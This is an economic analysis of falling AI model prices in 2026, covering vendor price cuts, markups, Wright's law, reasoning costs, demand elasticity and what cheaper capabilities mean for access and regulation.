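When a company cuts the price of a model already on sale, the model's size and training have not changed, so the cause has to be cheaper serving, a lower markup or both. OpenAI and Anthropic made several such cuts between July and September 2026, and also released cheaper replacements for existing models. The table takes its figures from a timeline of these changes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). The new prices of GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol match those on the companies' own pages.

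| Date | Change | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, price cut | $1 → $0.20 | $6 → $1.20 | $0.10 → $0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, cut for three months | $5 → $4 | $30 → $20 | $0.50 → $0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $1 → $0.25 |
| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 → $0.10 | $1.20 → $0.50 | $0.02 → $0.01 |
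| 22 September | GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol | $4 → $2 | $20 → $10 | $0.40 → $0.20 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5 → Opus 5.5 | $5 → $4 | $25 → $20 | $0.50 → $0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6 Sol → GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.20 → $0.10 |

The price of OpenAI's cheapest model fell tenfold for input and twelvefold for output in three months. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 in June at temporary prices of $2 for input and $10 for output, and in August it made those prices permanent instead of raising them as planned.

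OpenAI and Anthropic both attribute their lower prices to lower costs. OpenAI said its July price cuts came from more efficient models and serving software. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company gave the same explanation for those models' prices in September, citing better inference and caching. Woolf notes that Anthropic said Opus 5.5 is priced lower because it takes less computing power to run.

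The savings OpenAI has quantified are too small to explain Luna's fivefold price cut. A 20% lower serving cost and a 15% gain in token generation would together reduce the cost about 1.4-fold, even if both applied to Luna in full. Load balancing may account for some of the remaining factor of 3.5, and the launch price may not have reflected savings from earlier years. If neither contributed, the markup must have shrunk, and it must have been at least 250% before the cut if OpenAI still covers its costs at the new price. On the same day, OpenAI cut the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, which fits the published savings much better.

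The timing also suggests competition. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that price cuts often come months after a launch, but this one came after three weeks. It adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek had sold V4 Flash since April at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have lost to another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Customers can switch models by changing a single setting, so a seller with a worse offer loses business quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have responded to each other. They announced GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 on the same day, and a week later OpenAI set the price of cached input at 5% of the normal input price (*Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*), the same ratio as Anthropic's.

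Lower costs and competition can both contribute to the same price cut. A company whose costs have fallen can keep the saving as profit, but a competitor with lower prices makes that harder. The evidence for a shrinking markup is strongest for Luna. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5, a new model, as cheaper to run, so lower costs alone could explain the 20% cut in its main prices.

Some of the largest savings at a fixed level of performance came from new models in a cheaper product line. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model matches Fable 5.1 on most work. Its input and output prices are 60% lower than Fable 5.1's were three weeks earlier. GPT-6.1 Sol, released less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra, nearly matches it on coding and professional work at a fifth of the price. Outsiders can't tell how much of these savings came from lower costs and how much from a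 lower markup, because the model and the price changed together.

The cuts in cache prices matter more than their small dollar amounts suggest, but how much more is uncertain. Woolf estimates that cached input makes up 96% to 99% of spending on coding agents, which would mean that the 75% cut in Fable 5.1's cache price lowered the bill by almost as much. Anthropic's figures imply a smaller share for typical work. The company estimates that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. It cut the price of reading from the cache by 60% and its input and output prices by 20%. The price of writing to the cache also fell by 20% (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). If both models used the same number of tokens, a 40% saving would mean that cache reads made up half of the old bill. Opus 5.5 also uses fewer tokens per task, so their share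 was probably below half.

### Rising chip rents

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that tokens became cheaper in 2026 while GPUs became more expensive to rent. In the price identity, a higher rent raises the cost of a token, so cheaper chip rental can't explain the year's fall in prices. Either each chip-hour produced more tokens or markups shrank, by enough to more than offset the higher rent.

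Hardware may still have helped lower prices, since a newer chip can produce tokens at a lower cost even if it rents for more. Large developers also own many of their chips or rent them on long contracts, so current market rents may differ from what they pay.

Phillips goes further and concludes that the industry sells below cost and that the gap is growing. The two price series can't show this without the number of tokens produced per chip-hour. In the invented example, if the rent rises from $2 to $2.40 an hour while output rises from 1,000 to 2,500 tokens a second, the cost per million tokens still falls by just over half, from $0.56 to $0.27. A seller could then halve the price without reducing its percentage margin.

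The token prices in this comparison are also averages of what customers paid. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an index from Silicon Data fell 54%, from a peak of $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October. As with Ramp's average, part of that decline comes from cheaper models and caching, which can lower the average without any seller accepting a lower margin on a given model. The averages therefore overstate any fall in margins.

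### Wright's law

Another approach relates cost to experience without separating the causes. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists have since found similar patterns for many products. ARK Invest, an American fund manager, uses Wright's law in its forecasts of what AI will cost. If *Q* is the total quantity produced so far and *C*₁ the cost of the first unit, the law is:

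cost = *C*₁ × *Q*^(−*b*)

Each doubling of *Q* lowers the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*), called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 20%, a product that costs $10 today will cost $8 after total output doubles once and about $1.07 after it doubles ten times.

Price data alone cannot show whether language models follow this law. If total output grows at a steady exponential rate *g*, then ln(*Q*) rises in a straight line over time and so does the logarithm of the cost:

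ln(cost) = constant − *b* × *g* × *t*

This has the same form as the time trend that Epoch fitted to token prices. The slope gives only the product of *b* and *g*, so a high learning rate with slow growth can produce the same slope as a low learning rate with fast growth. Roodman's estimate of a 47% fall per quarter corresponds to a learning rate of 47% if total output doubles once a quarter, but only 27% if it doubles twice a quarter.

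The two accounts give different forecasts once growth in output slows. Suppose total output goes from doubling every quarter to doubling every year. A time trend still predicts that costs will fall 13× per year, while Wright's law predicts a fall of 1.9× per year. Testing the law would require figures for total tokens produced over a period when their growth rate changed. It would also require data on costs, because a cut in markup, such as the one that probably contributed to Luna's new price, would look like learning in price data.

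## What cheaper AI does to spending, access and regulation

The best available performance has become more expensive, even though a fixed level of performance gets cheaper every year. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each record-setting model on GPQA Diamond, the AIME practice papers and SWE-bench Verified. That cost rose 3× to 18× per year, because the newest models are larger and write out much more intermediate reasoning. For example, if the price per token falls to a tenth but a 1% improvement takes 100 times as many tokens, a new record costs 10 times as much as the last. The measured rates are rough because they are based on only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other tests.

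Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement in scores was associated with higher spending. They measured how fast scores rose over time, then repeated the calculation with the cost of running the benchmark held constant. On GPQA Diamond, the yearly gain on the logit scale dropped from 1.30 to 0.68, so about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. The same adjustment removed 19% of the gain on SWE-bench Verified and 15% on AIME. These are correlations. When the calculation included only the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, holding cost constant made no difference.

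### Ord and Denain on the cost of reasoning

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI disagree about whether these costs will last. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) starts from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it charted two ways to raise the model's score on AIME problems. Using 100 times as much computation to answer the problems raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculates that, at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL.

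A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but longer reasoning costs money at every use, so in Ord's words it "can't be made up in volume". RL was cheap to expand at first because it was a tiny part of the training bill. Ord estimates that by late 2025 RL spending had grown so large that another tenfold increase in it would multiply the whole bill several times over. That would leave longer reasoning as the main way to turn more computing power into better results.

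Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the burden of inference costs shrinks over time, because any given capability quickly gets cheaper after it first appears. Distillation produces smaller, cheaper models, and newer models need fewer tokens for the same answer. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost about three times as much each, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or 5× per year. Denain estimates that costs generally fall very roughly 5× to 10× per year.

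Denain accepts that harder tasks often take more steps and that the cost can be significant in the short run. Denain also qualifies the argument, warning that models below a certain size may never handle long tasks well, however good their training. Heavily distilled models tend to be brittle, and benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

Ord and Denain are both right, but about different buyers. A buyer who always wants the best available result faces the costs Ord describes with each new record, while one who needs a particular task done can wait for the price to drop. The later estimate of 13× per year suggests Denain's range was, if anything, conservative. Ord's account also fits some subjects better than others. On AIME, Gundlach and colleagues found that a $0.10 run matched what a $1.00 run had achieved three months earlier, and most of the progress there did not depend on higher spending.

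Denain also questions the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its chart and a better RL method can make the curve steeper. This criticism doesn't refute Ord's broader point, which depends only on longer reasoning contributing much of the gain.

Ord's later post *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) compared the cost of AI agents with human wages. It used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a person. At their most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work replaced, against $120 for an engineer. On tasks near its limit, which take a person 1.5 hours, OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, and notes that the prices for the OpenAI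 models were estimates. The method also tends to overstate costs near the limit. It divides the largest budget allowed for one task by the length of a task the model completes half the time, but a larger budget also lets the model complete some much longer tasks.

### Spending in 2026 and the Jevons paradox

A customer's bill depends on how many tasks it runs and what each one costs. Part of the 41% fall in Ramp's average token price between March and September 2026 came from businesses moving to cheaper models. Roytburg reports that frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, and that some companies had begun to steer employees away from those models by default. The top 1% of spenders cut spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

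People who expect AI revenue to keep growing often cite the Jevons paradox. In the 19th century the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. In AI, computing power corresponds to coal, and tokens to the work the engines did. The paradox therefore applies only if token use grows faster than efficiency, so that total computing power use also rises.

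Economists describe the response to a price change with the price elasticity of demand, *ε*. If it is constant, then:

tokens used = constant × price^(−*ε*)

spending = constant × price^(1−*ε*)

A price cut raises total spending if the price elasticity of demand is above 1, leaves it unchanged if elasticity is exactly 1, and lowers it if elasticity is below 1. If prices follow the computing power needed per token, an elasticity above 1 is also the condition for the Jevons paradox.

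Two sets of figures cover the autumn of 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) gives data from the marketplace OpenRouter. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) gives monthly figures that differ from OpenRouter's, but doesn't name the index behind them. The elasticities in the table come from applying the formula to the changes in tokens and price.

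| Data | Period in 2026 | Tokens | Average price | Spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Week of 5 January to week of 16 November | 44-fold | −83% | 7.6-fold | 2.2 |
| OpenRouter | Four weeks to mid-November, against the previous four | +39% | −28% | about 0% | 1.0 |
| Unnamed index | October to November | +79% | −39% | +8% | 1.2 |

The full year fits the Jevons paradox, but the autumn figures barely do. In the unnamed index, spending growth slowed from 40% in October to 8% in November. OpenRouter's estimate of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. That is close to one, the level at which lower prices stop increasing spending. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, instead describes elasticity as falling ever closer to zero, where lower prices would not increase use at all.

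None of these elasticities isolates the effect of price. Token use also grew because models improved and agents spread, which makes demand look more responsive to price than it is. The drop in elasticity from 5.5 to 1.2 in half a year may mean that this other growth slowed, not that customers became less sensitive to price.

OpenRouter also covers only part of the market, mostly developers. The Chinese financial news site 中财网, in *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026), notes that the data exclude free models, direct subscriptions and requests made through customers' own accounts with the model companies. It also reports that large firms tended to keep the savings, while growing companies with AI at the centre of their products used more tokens. The model companies' own bills were still rising steeply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at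 nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing 4× per year. That figure includes training and research, so it doesn't show how much customers' use of computing power grew.

The average price paid is also a poor guide to the price of a fixed level of capability. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and another costs $1, and customers split their use equally between them. The average is $5.50. If the cheaper model's share grows to 80%, the average falls 49% to $2.80, although neither model's price has changed.

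Something similar probably happened in November. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded the daily list prices of 374 paid models and found 129 price cuts and 123 increases, with 83% of the models staying at the same price all month. The count gives every model equal weight, so a few cuts to popular models could still have lowered the average price. But the article on the unnamed index mentions growing use of Tencent's Hy4 Flash and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which suggests customers were moving to cheaper models.

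### Who gains access

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of falling costs. The *access effect* is that reaching a given level of performance takes less money over time, so more people and organisations can afford it. The *performance effect* is that the same budget buys better performance, which lets the biggest spenders reach higher performance than before.

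Suppose a large developer is the first to reach the level of performance that a new capability requires. After further gains in efficiency, a medium-sized company can reach it too, and eventually an individual can. By then, the same gains have taken the large developer well past that level. The large developer therefore stays ahead as capabilities spread, unless performance reaches a point where further improvement is of little use.

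Pilz and colleagues developed this argument for the cost of training a model. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The argument also applies to inference, except that a customer who buys inference depends on someone else to train the model and make it available. The seller can monitor use and refuse customers, but loses that control if it publishes the model's parameters.

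Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open-weight models that run on a single consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less. A copy of the underlying analysis on Longterm Wiki puts the lag at 6 to 12 months on a gaming GPU that costs under $2,500. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that if the cost of the best results keeps rising, access to them may concentrate among users with large budgets. A student in 2026 could run a model at home that is about as capable as last year's best, yet be unable to afford to use this year's best model for many tasks.

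### Whether restrictions only buy time

Epoch AI concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year", which complicates regulation. For instance, a government might allow only vetted customers to use a model with a dangerous capability. If everyone else can soon get the same capability cheaply elsewhere, the restriction only delays its spread.

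The length of the delay depends on how fast the price falls. At 13× per year, a capability that costs $10,000 per use today will cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two. The table compares this with other estimates and shows when the cost reaches $100, an arbitrary mark of wide affordability. The top row assumes that the rate slows steadily from 75× to 4.7× over two years, the pattern that Roodman and Bye found for new capabilities.

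| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | After one year | After two years | Time to reach $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75×, slowing to 4.7× | Roodman and Bye, new capability | about $270 | about $28 | 16 months |
| 13× | Roodman, average | $770 | $59 | 22 months |
| 5.3× | Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | $1,890 | $360 | 33 months |
| 1.6× | Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified, all models | $6,250 | $3,900 | nearly 10 years |

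The lowest rate comes from very few models, and a buyer who picks the best offers would see costs fall faster. But it is the only rate in the table based on work with real software, which is closer to a cyberattack than science questions are. If costs fall that slowly, a restriction could hold for most of a decade.

All of these rates come from released models. A capability that every developer withholds has no market price, and improvements in serving efficiency don't make it available. Restricting a frontier model may also slow the arrival of cheaper imitators, since developers often distil small models from large ones. But the capability can still spread. Other developers can eventually afford to train an equivalent model, and the restriction lasts only until one of them chooses not to follow it. Pilz and colleagues also point to the risk that someone steals the parameters.

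A benchmark may also be a poor measure of the danger, since scores in mathematics or chess do not show whether a model can help someone break into a network or make a pathogen. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. The usual estimates of the lag may therefore be several months too short. They can also be too long, because some dangerous tools don't need a frontier model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of specialised biological models, which can be trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

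The decline may also not continue at the same rate. Roodman and Bye leave the question open, and Denain thinks small models may reach a limit. A slower decline would make restrictions last longer. A high starting price would too, since Ord argues that a new capability may at first be too expensive for most people to misuse. But high starting prices also make safety testing harder for regulators. If a model performs much better when a user spends thousands of dollars on a task, a safety test on a small budget can miss what a wealthy user could do with it.

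The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, instead takes the 13× estimate as one reason that "the open-model threat is not as large as it appears". Frontier developers' models are getting better, and also cheaper at every level of performance, so customers have less reason to switch to an open model. He seems to mean the threat to those developers' business, and some evidence supports that argument. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open or Chinese models, according to Roytburg. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic.

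The argument is much weaker if the threat is misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack may choose an open model because nobody can monitor its use or cut off access, and cheaper closed models wouldn't remove that advantage. Low prices for closed models could still reduce the danger indirectly if they left developers of open models with too little revenue to keep training and publishing strong ones.

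Delay can be worthwhile in itself. Pilz and colleagues call the interval between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users a critical period. In that time, developers can share what they know with governments, and defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have anything comparable. This works less well where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biology. For biology, they suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which remain useful however cheap the models become.
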